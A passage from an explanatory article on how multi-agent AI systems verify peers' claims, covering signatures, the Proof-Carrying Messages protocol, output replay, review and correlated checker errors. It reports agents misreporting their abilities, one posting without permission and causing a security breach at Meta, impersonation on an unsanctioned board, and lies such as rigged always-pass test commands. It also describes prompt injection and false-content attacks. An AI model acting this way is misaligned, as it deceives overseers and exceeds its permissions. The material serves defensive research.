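Suppose the first two agents chose A, and the third replaces its quick test with a proper check that is right 80% of the time. The check favours B by 4 to 1, which is weaker than the 5.4 to 1 in favour of A, so the agent sensibly still chooses A. If it posts only its choice, the check has no effect on anyone. The check would have to be right more than about 84% of the time to change the agent's decision.

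If the agent also posts the result of its check, later agents can add it to their own evidence. If the fourth agent runs a separate check of the same quality that also points to B, the two checks together favour B by 16 to 1, and the fourth agent switches. Even the original 70% test is useful when its result is public. After one contrary result, the evidence stands at two results against one. The next agent to get a contrary result then faces a tie and follows its own test, so its choice again gives later agents information.

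More public evidence steadily lowers the risk. If agents keep posting their test results until one fix leads by four instead of two, the share of sequences that settle on the wrong fix falls from 15.5% to 3.3%, while the average number of tests rises from three or four to about nine. This works only if the extra tests are independent, because six agents that rerun the same flawed test add no new evidence.

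### Failures on record

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts failures into 14 types and applies the list to records of 1,642 runs by seven multi-agent systems. Missing or incomplete verification accounted for 8.2% of the failures and incorrect verification for 9.1%, or about 17% together. The paper's verification category also includes stopping too early, which brings the category's total to 23.5%.

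These figures are a rough guide to the harm from unchecked posts. The verification types mostly concern agents that failed to test a finished product, which is different from believing a peer. An AI model did the labelling, and the runs used models such as GPT-4o, now well out of date. A small trial provides better evidence that checking made a difference. Cemri and colleagues added a verification step to ChatDev, a system whose agents play the roles in a software company, and its success rate rose by 15.6%.

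*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the same list to compare failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because an agent can wrongly approve a result only if the result is wrong.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents test what their peers tell them. It covered more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different principals on tasks such as legal work, customer records and contract negotiation, using recent models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The researchers found no case in which an agent refetched a document or went back to a source to test a peer's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they checked facts only where the system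 forced them to.

The result does not mean that agents never check. The researchers used software to label most of the behaviour, and they acknowledge that it may have missed some. Each agent also held private files that the others could not open, so an agent reading a claim could often test it only by asking again.

In one case, an agent reported that it had no web access because its built-in browser was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a short script. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that a false report of this kind led the whole group to agree that access was impossible and to stop trying. Another attempt would have exposed the error, but the agents saw no reason to make one once they believed the report.

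Another group's lead agent accepted quotations that a peer had supplied from four websites. It did not open any of the sites, but cited "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" in its final report. All its evidence had come through that peer, so a mistake by the peer could have affected every quotation.

Agents did not always stop an error they noticed. One shopping agent read a merchant's claim that an item would be back in stock in 18 days and saw a warehouse record listing available units. It noted the contradiction but still abandoned the purchase. In the chain and network calculations, a catch counts only if the agent then does something about the error, so catch rates that measure detection alone make a team look safer than it is.

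In March 2026, an AI agent's post led to a real security incident at Meta, although a person, not another agent, acted on it. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question from the company's forum, and the agent posted an answer there without permission. Another employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours, employees without authorisation could access systems that held sensitive company and user data. Meta told The Verge that nobody had mishandled user data (*A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta*, 2026).

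## Checking who wrote a post and what evidence comes with it

A reader can check which agent wrote a post and whether anything supports it besides the poster's own claim. Software can do both without understanding the post, so these checks take little computation, but they don't show whether the advice is good.

### How a digital signature works

On a simple message board, the poster's name is just text that the poster typed, so any agent can post under any name. A digital signature prevents this by tying the post to a secret. Each poster has a pair of linked numbers called keys: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the rules for federal agencies, and NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes the process. If an agent signed the library fix with one of the common algorithms,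 the steps would be:

1. The poster's software runs the post through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code called a digest. Changing a single character of the post changes the digest.
2. The software uses the digest and the private key to compute the signature, then publishes the post and signature together.
3. The reader gets the poster's public key from a source it trusts and computes the digest of the post it received.
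4. The reader's software tests the signature against this digest and the public key. The test succeeds only if someone used the matching private key to sign exactly this text.

A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key signed the post and that nobody has changed it since. If the signature check fails, the reader cannot confirm the post's origin, but the content may still be correct.

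The reader also has to know who owns the key. NIST points out that anyone can create a pair of keys and sign a message as the President of the United States. One remedy is a certificate, in which an authority the reader trusts confirms who owns a key. An agent's key could belong to a company, a program or a single working session. The signature does not show which model wrote the post, and one model may write posts signed with thousands of different keys. Reputation systems, which score posters on their record, still need stable identities.

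Signatures help only if readers check them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines OpenAI test agents that shared an unsanctioned message board. In July 2026, after one agent had impersonated another, the agents began signing some messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

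### What a signature leaves open

A signature on the library fix would reveal whether an impostor had used another agent's name or someone had altered the command. The honest mistake would still pass, because the poster would have signed a wrong diagnosis it believed. The stale version would also pass, since a signature stays valid after the maintainers announce a security flaw. An attacker could sign the malicious version with its own key, or trick a reputable agent into signing it.

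Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, tested 192 messages that made false claims about what an agent had done or what a person had approved. Checking the signature alone caught none of them.

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula considered how a computer could safely run a program from a stranger. A signature can show that a trusted person or tool produced the program, but Necula called this weak because even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously.

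Necula instead proposed that the producer attach a mathematical proof that the program is safe. The recipient, who will run the program, first publishes safety rules, such as which parts of memory a program may read. Software uses the rules and the program to derive a logical statement that, if true, guarantees the program obeys the rules. The producer must prove this statement, and the recipient derives the same statement and checks the proof with a small, fast program. Finding the proof may be hard, but the producer only does it once. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe.

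One of Necula's examples is a short program that adds up the numbers in a list. Its proof shows that it reads only permitted memory and that it returns an integer if it finishes. The rules do not require the integer to be the correct total, so a program that added wrongly could pass. Necula and Lee had introduced the method a year earlier, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), for programs that run inside the core of an operating system.

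Most of what agents tell one another has no such proof. For example, a manager's approval of a refund can be established by a reliable record but not by logical argument.

### Proof-Carrying Messages

Ghosh adapted Necula's idea to agents in October 2026. In the Proof-Carrying Messages protocol (PCM), an agent supports a claim with records that somebody else wrote. It works as follows:

1. Before an agent uses a tool, it contacts a signing service that it cannot control. The service allows the call, refuses it or asks a person, and writes the decision in a log. The service holds all the keys, and the agent cannot write to the log.
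2. For calls that matter, a separate program called an executor runs the tool and reports the result to the service. When the agent runs the tool itself, the service marks the result as the agent's own report.
3. To send a message, the agent attaches the log records that support each claim and asks the service to sign everything together. The service signs only in the name of the agent that is asking, and adds the time and a number that it uses only once.
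4. The reader's software checks the signature, confirms that the message is meant for this reader and is not a repeat, and then checks that the attached records come from the log and support the claims. It needs no connection to the service, only a copy of its public key.

A reader can confirm that a record is in the log without seeing the other records. The service hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one hash represents the whole log. It signs this final hash. To prove that a record belongs to a log of n records, the agent supplies at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, which the reader combines with the record to recompute the final hash. This takes at most 4 hashes for a log of 9 records and 20 for a log of a million. If the record has been altered, the recomputed hash won't match the signed one.

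The reader's software marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim is proven if a record that the agent did not write shows what the claim states. It is unproven if there is no evidence, if the only evidence is the agent's own report, or if the records show less than the agent claims. It has failed if the evidence is invalid or contradicts it. The software rejects the whole message if any claim has failed. If no claim has failed but at least one is unproven, it accepts the message with a warning that part of it rests on the sender's word.

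The first version covers claims that a set of tests passed, that a named person approved something, that the agent reached a particular web server, and that it wrote a file with particular contents.

### The $120 refund

In Ghosh's main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. Agent A supports the request with three claims: Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, the refund tests passed, and A fetched the order from the right server. In an ordinary message, B would have only A's word for these claims. Malicious text might have misled A, or A might have reported a failed test as a success.

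Under PCM, A first asks the signing service for permission to request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. The service asks Alice whether she approves these exact terms. Once she answers, its log holds three linked records: what A asked to do, the question to Alice and her answer.

Agent A attaches all three to its message. Alice's answer alone would not be enough, because agents choose the names of their own calls. Agent A could ask to read a harmless file, name that call "refund-81-approved", and present Alice's approval of it as approval of the refund. The first record shows what she approved. The service also issues a signed permit containing the limits, and B's software checks the $120 and the order number against the permit.

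To prove the second claim, A needs an executor's record that the exact test command ran and succeeded. To prove the third, A needs a record of a successful connection to the server, because a record of an attempt would not prove it.

The table shows how B's software responds to variations on the request.

| What agent A sends | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $120 request with the records of Alice's approval | Accepted | The approval covers this request |
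| The same, plus "the tests passed" without evidence | Accepted with a warning | Only A's word supports the tests |
| The same, plus A's own report of the test result | Accepted with a warning | A's report is still only A's word |
| The same, plus an executor's record of the test result | Accepted | Someone other than A recorded the result |
| The same, but with a test command written so that it always reports success | Rejected | The command does not show that the tests passed |
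| $120 request with one approval record altered | Rejected | The record no longer matches its hash |
| $500 request with the records of Alice's approval | Rejected | The amount exceeds $200 |

After a warning, B still decides whether to pay. A company that does not want B to decide can list the claims a refund requires and have the software reject any request with an unproven claim on that list.

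### How well it works and what it costs

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from runs in which agents' tests, web requests and approvals actually took place. Of these messages, 712 were lies.

| Check | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| None | 712 |
| Signature only | 643 |
| Three existing protocols combined | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

The three existing protocols cover payment permissions, public logs and signed web requests. Even used together, they miss about half the lies, because none has a rule connecting a claim about an agent's work to a record that would prove it.

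PCM rejected 626 lies and accepted another 76 with a warning. Its catch rate is 98.6% if readers don't rely on claims that carry a warning, but 88% if they do. Agents sometimes act on a claim they have reason to doubt. The shopping agent, for example, gave up its purchase despite seeing a record that the item was in stock. A company may therefore prefer to enforce the warnings in software.

The false alarm rate depends on how the sender writes. Of 83 honest messages in the expected form, the software accepted 69, accepted 12 with a warning and rejected 2. The 12 left out a setting that ties an approval to the current request. In the 2 rejected cases, the agent had reached the server, but the server replied that the page did not exist, and the log recorded the call as a failure. The software rejected 18 of another 35 true messages, which used unusual formats, such as an amount written as "12000.0"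 instead of "12000".

Ghosh designed both PCM and the lies used to test it, and modelled the rival protocols from their specifications, so the comparison may favour PCM. The results still fell short of Ghosh's targets of accepting no lies and proving at least 99% of honest claims (PCM proved 97.4%). An earlier round accepted 23 of 687 lies. In some of these, the agent used Alice's approval of a $5 refund to support a request for $50. Ghosh fixed that fault before the final test, but people trying to defeat the protocol may find others.

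A message with one proven claim is 4 to 6 kilobytes, 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof. Checking a message takes about a millisecond, so one processor could check the 2.7 million messages from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project in about 45 minutes. The language model never has to read the evidence, so the extra length need not use tokens. After a call, the sender waits about a second before it can get proof of the call from the log.

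These figures leave out the larger costs of setting up the service, sending important calls through executors, and having people answer requests for approval.

### Claims the protocol cannot support

PCM never treats an agent's own report as proof. In Ghosh's test, it marked all 72 claims that rested only on such reports as unproven, including the true ones. An agent that runs its tests in its own process therefore cannot prove to PCM that they passed, even if its report is honest.

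A record can also be out of date, because it shows only what was true when it was made. All ten lies that PCM accepted relied on outdated records. In five of them, the tests had passed, then the code changed and the tests failed, but the agent cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent had written a file twice and cited the first version. A reader can reduce this risk by refusing evidence that is older than a set limit or that predates the last change it knows about. If it has the file, it can compare the contents with the evidence.

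The sender chooses which records to attach, so it cannot use them to prove that something did not happen, such as a second refund on the same order. Proof that a test command succeeded also does not show that the tests were good, because some test programs report success when they have run no tests, and an agent may have edited the settings that decide which tests run. Ghosh tells readers to accept only test commands they already know.

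For the library fix, the poster could prove that its tests passed after it installed the older release. It could not prove that the newer release had caused the error, because none of the four kinds of claim covers causes. If deleting some leftover files had actually solved the problem, the poster's honest mistake would still come with valid evidence.

The protocol also makes everyone depend on the signing service. Necula's recipients needed to trust only their own rules and proof checker, but a reader of PCM messages must trust that the service recorded events correctly. Anyone who steals the service's key can forge messages, permits and log records. Ghosh recommends running the service under a separate user account, on a separate machine or in another organisation, so that a compromised agent cannot reach it.

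### Re-running part of a model's output

A reader may also want to know whether a post came from the model and prompt the poster named. A poster could use a cheaper model to save money, or insert a few sentences of its own into a genuine answer. A company selling access to a model could also make substitutions that customers cannot see. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists several, including a smaller model, a compressed version of the advertised one and a reduced reasoning budget.

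*Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) proposes checking whether a particular language model wrote a text by using the same model to generate part of it again. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Models often choose tokens partly at random, but a model should produce the same text again if it runs on the same hardware with the same settings and the same starting number for the random choices. To check tokens 743 to 792 of an answer, a reader gives its own copy of the model the prompt and the first 742 tokens, generates the next 50 and compares them with the original.

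The researchers tried this with a 792-token answer from Llama 3, a model that anyone can download.

| What the model generated | Time | Saving compared with the full answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 792 tokens | 32.13 seconds | – |
| Last 50 tokens | 2.59 seconds | 12.4 times faster |
| Last 200 tokens | 10.01 seconds | 3.2 times faster |
| Last 400 tokens | 19.85 seconds | 1.6 times faster |

The saving comes entirely from checking less of the answer. Each checked token took about a quarter longer than a token in the original run.

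One short check would usually be enough to reveal that a different model wrote the whole answer, but it could easily miss a few inserted sentences. Chong and colleagues therefore divide the answer into k segments and have q readers each check r of them at random. If someone has tampered with f segments, the probability that at least one reader finds the tampering is

1 − [C(k − f, r) / C(k, r)]^q

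where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r segments from k. With 2 altered segments out of 20, ten readers checking one segment each find the tampering 65% of the time. If each checks two segments, they find it 88% of the time. But ten readers checking two segments each do about as much work in total as one reader regenerating all 20, which would find the tampering every time. The random method spreads the work without reducing it. If only one segment has been altered, ten single checks find it just 40% of the time, and one segment is ample room for a harmful command.

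The method needs almost identical conditions for generating the text and checking it. When the researchers generated text on one model of graphics processor and checked it on another, the check failed even though nobody had tampered with anything. Tiny differences in how the processors round numbers can change a token, which then affects every later token.

Using the same equipment may not be enough to reproduce an output. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the likeliest next token, and produced 80 different outputs. One cause is that servers process requests in batches, whose size can affect rounding. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), an earlier remedy made results independent of batch size but reduced throughput by about 20%. That paper proposes recording the batch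 size and other conditions alongside the output, so that a checker can recreate those conditions and expect an exact match.

*DiFR* instead tolerates small differences and looks for larger ones. From 300 tokens of output, it can distinguish a heavily compressed copy of a model from the original almost perfectly. Some related methods compare the model's internal calculations instead of its words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the model afterwards and record the matching calculations. A match therefore doesn't show that the model chose the words.

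All methods that re-run the model require a copy of it, which readers do not have for most commercial systems. *FlashProve-Next* aims to remove this requirement with a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary processor without learning the model's private details.

To repeat an agent's output, a reader would also need everything in its prompt, which may include company files, private messages and the results of many tool calls by the time the agent writes a post. Even a successful re-run would not show that those tool results were genuine. If someone had inserted a false test result into the prompt, the model would repeat the same mistaken conclusion and the check would pass.

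## Checking whether a claim is true or a solution works

A post with a valid signature and genuine records can still contain bad advice. A reader has to test the content to find out whether the problem exists, the claim is true or the solution works. The table lists eight ways to do this, roughly in order from least to most resources required.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses | Rough cost |
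|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with what the reader knows | The post, the reader's files and general knowledge | Contradictions | Facts new to the reader, false beliefs it shares | Seconds |
| Compare with other posts | Posts on the same subject | Agreement or conflict | Errors the posters copied or made alike | A search and some reading |
| Look up outside sources | Specific claims | Support, refutation or nothing | Very recent or private facts, false sources | Several searches per claim |
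| Reproduce the problem | The reported conditions | The same fault, or none | A wrong explanation of a real fault | One run, plus setup |
| Run the solution against tests in an isolated environment | The solution, the tests and a copy of the project | Passes and failures | Anything the tests don't cover | Seconds to hours, plus setup |
| Solve the task again independently | The task without the posted answer | A second answer to compare | Mistakes both solvers make | About the same as the original work |
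| Ask a second agent to review | The task and the posted answer | A verdict, sometimes with a fix | Errors both agents overlook | Cents to dollars |
| Machine-checked proof | A formal statement and its proof | Confirmation that the proof is valid | A formal statement that differs from the intended claim | Often hours to write, far less to check |

The order varies with the task. A long test run can cost more than a review, for example.

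### What the reader knows and what others have posted

An agent can compare a post with files it can read or with what its model learned in training. Files are better for exact details such as names and version numbers, because a model's knowledge may be wrong or out of date.

An agent can also test its own judgment by considering a claim and its opposite separately. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used pairs of statements such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and software can detect the contradiction without having the correct answer. The check misses errors where a model accepts only the false statement, because its answers are consistent. It exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted, depending on the comparison.

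An agent can check a post by comparing it with others on the same subject. If two posts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the agent knows which claims to check further. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the posters may have copied one another.

### False content without a hidden instruction

Many defences against malicious text look for instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or file, and an agent that reads it obeys. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, points out that an attacker can achieve the same result by making false claims.

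Suppose an agent is looking for a cheap flight. One seller offers a ticket for £100 and tells the agent to ignore cheaper competitors. A filter can detect that command. Another seller offers the ticket for £100 and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. If the promise is false, the agent loses its user's money, but the offer contains no command for a filter to detect. An honest seller could make the same offer in the same words.

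The only way to tell the two sellers apart is to look for evidence elsewhere. Schlichtkrull proposes that agents borrow the methods of automated fact-checking, in five steps:

1. Choose which claims to check, since searching for evidence is expensive.
2. Search for evidence for and against each claim. False claims often recur, so somebody may already have published a fact-check.
3. Find out how reliable the sources are, including the source of the claim.
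4. Decide whether to believe the claim, with a rule for cases where the evidence is missing or contradictory.
5. Tell the user what the agent believed or rejected, and why.

Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 invented scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document. Each model had to decide whether to include the document in a summary for its user. The models included it 88% of the time on average. The average fell to 39% when they also saw a sentence refuting the document, 15% when they saw a critical assessment of its source, and 5% when they saw both.

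The experiment shows that models can use good evidence, but they did not have to find it, because the researcher supplied the refutations and assessments. According to the paper, the best fact-checking systems of the time judged only 60–65% of real-world claims correctly. The test also used only misleading documents, so the experiment did not measure a false alarm rate.

Fake charities were the hardest category, and nearly every model forwarded nearly every appeal. Real appeals after a disaster are also hard to check, because people donate most before much evidence has appeared online. Attackers can also plant false evidence, so an agent that can make payments needs other safeguards besides checking.

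### Reproducing a fault and testing a fix

When a post concerns software, the reader can often check it by running code instead of searching for evidence. Reproducing a fault shows that it exists. To test an explanation of the fault, the reader has to change the supposed cause and keep everything else the same.

An agent can test a posted fix by running it in an isolated environment, such as a copy of the project with no passwords and no access to other systems. The result doesn't depend on any model's opinion, but it is only as reliable as the tests.

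Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, show that a program can pass many tests and still contain errors. They asked coding agents to write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, using a specification from a 1986 experiment with human programmers. Of 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. When the researchers ran each of these 48 programs on a million random inputs, the programs gave a wrong result on an average of 387 inputs. A program with that failure rate has only a 7% chance of failing any of 200 random tests. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 7,700 tests.

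Tests can also be broken. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) found that the tests an earlier study released for one set of programming problems never ran the lines that compared results with the right answers. Before relying on a report that all tests passed, an agent can run the tests on a version of the code it knows is faulty and see whether they fail.

If the same agent writes a fix and the tests for it, it may overlook the same case in both. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites earlier research in which tests written by language models repeated the models' own errors.

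### A second solution or a review

An agent that solves a task again should not see the posted answer, because it might copy it. Ron and colleagues used their 48 programs to test how much independent solutions help. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had to interpret.

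Having three programs vote on each result still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of possible groups of three had no failures. This required writing and running three programs instead of one.

A reviewer starts from the posted answer, which usually saves work. Farrag had six current models review short Python and Java programs against a written requirement. When asked only for a verdict, the models caught 99% of the buggy programs and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the correct ones. When also asked for an explanation and a fix, they wrongly flagged 5.9% of the correct programs, but 93% of their fixes for buggy programs passed the tests.

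Reviewers did much worse in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which tested them on 30 pieces of work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the work found a combined 43% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 57%. Two reviews by the different model did about as well as the mixed pair, so it may simply have been a better reviewer.

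The two studies used different models, but the tasks probably explain much of the gap. Farrag's reviewers had to decide whether a short program met a clear requirement, while Song's had to find every error in a longer piece, including omissions. A catch rate measured on one kind of work is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another.

A reviewer that rewrites an answer can make a correct answer wrong. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models 116 programming problems and had each model review its own solutions and the other's. The reviewer could not run the code, and returned either the original program or a revised one.

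| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Added cost per problem | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | $0.25 | 74 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | $0.12 | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | $0.16 | 50 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | $0.16 | 32 seconds |

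In the last row, the weaker programmer revised the stronger one's programs and broke working solutions to 11% of the problems. Running the original and revised programs on a few tests would probably have prevented some of this.

Claude could solve 91.4% of the problems from scratch for $0.23 each. Having it review GPT-5.5's solutions instead (first row) cost slightly more and gave a slightly worse result. When a strong agent is available, having it do the task can be better than having it check a weaker agent's attempt.

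### Machine-checked proof

A proof checker such as Lean catches errors that a human or AI reviewer might overlook. But it cannot check whether the formal statement matches what people intended, so it would accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement.

Someone also has to write the proof in a form that the checker can read. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, translating and verifying the proof took about a fifth as long as finding it. Settling a famous problem is worth the extra time, but most posts are less important and harder to state mathematically.

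### The library fix

The library fix had three bad versions. The first was an honest mistake about the cause of the error, which was really leftover files. The second was outdated advice to install a release with a security flaw. The third was a malicious command that installed a package with a slightly misspelled name.

| Check | Honest mistake | Outdated post | Malicious post |
|---|---|---|---|
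| Compare with the reader's own project | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if software compares the package name with the project's list |
| Compare with other posts | Catches it if someone has found the real cause | Catches it if someone has mentioned the flaw | Catches it if a victim has noticed |
| Look up outside sources | Probably misses it | Catches it in the maintainers' announcement | Catches it if the reader looks up the official name |
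| Reproduce the problem | Catches it if the reader tries the latest release in a clean copy | Misses it | Misses it |
| Run the fix in isolation | Catches it if the leftover files are still there | Misses it | Catches it if the software records an attempt to send data |
| Solve the task again | May find the leftover files | May choose the same release | Avoids the package if the solver never sees the command |
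| Ask a second agent to review | May question the cause | Catches it if the agent looks for announcements | Catches it if the agent notices the spelling |

A proof is of little use here, because nobody has a formal statement of what caused the build to fail.

Three of the quicker checks would probably catch all three versions. The reader can compare the package name with the project's list, look for announcements about both releases, and build a clean copy with the latest release. If the clean build succeeds, the reader does not need the fix. The checks might take a few minutes, mostly for the build.

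### When checking costs less than producing

Checking an answer takes little work when the reader can skip the search that produced it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take an enormous amount of computing, but multiplying them to check the answer is almost instant. An agent may try thirty changes before a program builds, but another agent reading its post only has to try the one that worked.

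*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that programmers and mathematicians often have direct tests of this kind, but people checking a business report rarely do. They may have to trace each figure to its source, redo the calculations and work out what several documents require. This can take nearly as long as writing the report.

Checking open-ended research can take as much work as doing it. Suppose an agent posts that a new training method makes models 3% more accurate. To confirm this, a reader has to train models with and without the method, probably several times, because results vary by chance. The reader can quickly check the arithmetic or look for errors in the code, but neither shows that the effect is real.

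A claim that something doesn't exist also takes a lot of work to check. If an agent reports that no published method solves a problem, one counterexample refutes the claim, but confirming it takes a search at least as wide as the poster's. Other claims can't be tested at all when the reader has to act. A forecast may not be proved right or wrong for years, and agents can disagree about which of two designs is more elegant without either being mistaken.

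Preparing an isolated copy of a large project may take hours, which is too long for testing one small fix but worthwhile if agents use the copy to test hundreds.

### VeriHarness

Zhang and colleagues developed a method for checking work that has no ready-made test, such as legal memos and business spreadsheets. A model first makes ten separate attempts at a task. The same model then checks them, with access to the source files but not to the correct answers or the grading criteria:

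1. In one session, the "disagreement resolver" finds claims on which the attempts differ and looks for evidence to settle them.
2. In another, the "consensus challenger" takes claims that all ten attempts share, considers how each could be wrong and tests those possibilities. It also looks for requirements that every attempt overlooked.
3. A third session reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it.

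In one example, the task is to report a company's revenue. Two attempts give 100 million from a draft report, and a third gives 120 million from the final report. All three label the figure as US dollars. The resolver finds that the final report replaced the draft, and the challenger finds that the currency should be euros. The corrected answer is €120 million, which none of the attempts gave.

The researchers tested the method on five sets of tasks with two models. It raised the average score over a single attempt by 6.2 points (from 47.2 to 53.4) with Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 6.4 points with Claude Opus 4.8. Choosing an attempt without correcting it raised the score by 4.4 and 4.1 points, respectively. When an agent chose with the same tools but without the procedure, the gain was only about half as large, and majority voting added less than one point.

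Checking and choosing cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude. Adding corrections roughly tripled these costs. Neither figure includes the ten attempts, which cost about $40 per task. The researchers spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or around $4 each. The method makes most sense where a better answer is worth many times the price of an ordinary one.

In a set of legal, banking and consulting tasks, even when all ten Claude attempts agreed on an answer, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

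The challenger never rejected a correct shared claim, but it missed many shared errors. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, while the error was in a later step. For example, it might recalculate a company's total sales and confirm the figure, but miss that all ten attempts had then divided it by the wrong number of customers.

A checker with access to the evidence can still miss errors if it looks in the same places as the agents that did the work. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the checker written lists of common mistakes. They also let the model improve these lists using tasks it had got wrong, which added another 6.8 points on one set of new tasks and 3.7 on another. One rule it learned was that repeating a calculation and getting the same result as the ten attempts does not confirm the answer. The model needed graded past tasks to learn such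 rules.

### The mathematics of shared errors

Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss m² of the errors. If their misses have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, both miss

m² + r·m(1 − m)

The second term is the covariance, which measures how much more often both checkers miss the same error than they would if their misses were independent. With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, it adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8 percentage points, so 12% of errors get past both checkers instead of 4%.

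The second checker catches 80% of all errors but only 40% of those the first checker misses. In the earlier 20-step chain, adding an independent second checker cut the chance of an error from 8% to 1.6%. Adding one whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first checker's would cut it only to about 5%.

Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula for checkers with different miss rates, p₁ and p₂:

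p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Adding a different checker may be no better than adding a similar one. Suppose the first checker misses 20% of errors. If the second is a similar model that also misses 20%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, about 12% of errors get past both. If the second is a less similar model that misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.3, the result is still about 12%, because the higher miss rate offsets the lower correlation.

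### Adding more checks of the same kind

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) shows why adding more checks makes up for correlation between checks less than one might expect.

Some errors are harder to spot than others, so repeating the same kind of check catches a smaller share of the remaining errors each time. Suppose there are 100 errors, and a check misses 10% of the 50 easy ones and 50% of the 50 hard ones. The first check misses 5 easy errors and 25 hard ones, so it catches 70. The remaining 30 are mostly hard, so a second check catches only 17 of them, or 57%.

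Han calculates the effect for a case in which half of all answers are wrong before checking, each check misses 30% of errors on average, and the correlation is 0.3. The system accepts only answers that pass every check, and correct answers always pass.

| Number of checks | Wrong among accepted answers, if checks are independent | Wrong among accepted answers, with correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
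| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Someone who measured one check and assumed that checks fail independently would expect five checks to leave about 1 wrong answer in 400, but the real figure would be about 1 in 21.

The problem is worse if the checks can never catch some errors. Suppose 10% of wrong answers pass any number of checks. If 50 of 100 answers are right and 50 are wrong, 5 of the wrong ones will always be accepted, so at least 5 of every 55 accepted answers, or 9%, will be wrong.

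Extra checks can make accepted answers less reliable when they also reject correct ones. In another of Han's examples, each check rejects a third of correct answers on average. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises to 79% with five checks, then falls to 62% with twenty. By then the checks are removing correct answers faster than the few remaining errors, which nearly always pass.

Han tested the theory only on simulated data. The theory also assumes that all the checks are equally likely to miss a given error, which suits repeated checks by one model better than a mixture of methods.

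### How often different models make the same mistakes

Recent measurements suggest that models' errors are substantially correlated, even when different companies made the models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

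If the correlation between judges is r, k judges are equivalent to roughly k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Some of the sentences were ambiguous enough that people disagreed about them too, so a judge who departed from the majority view was not always clearly wrong.

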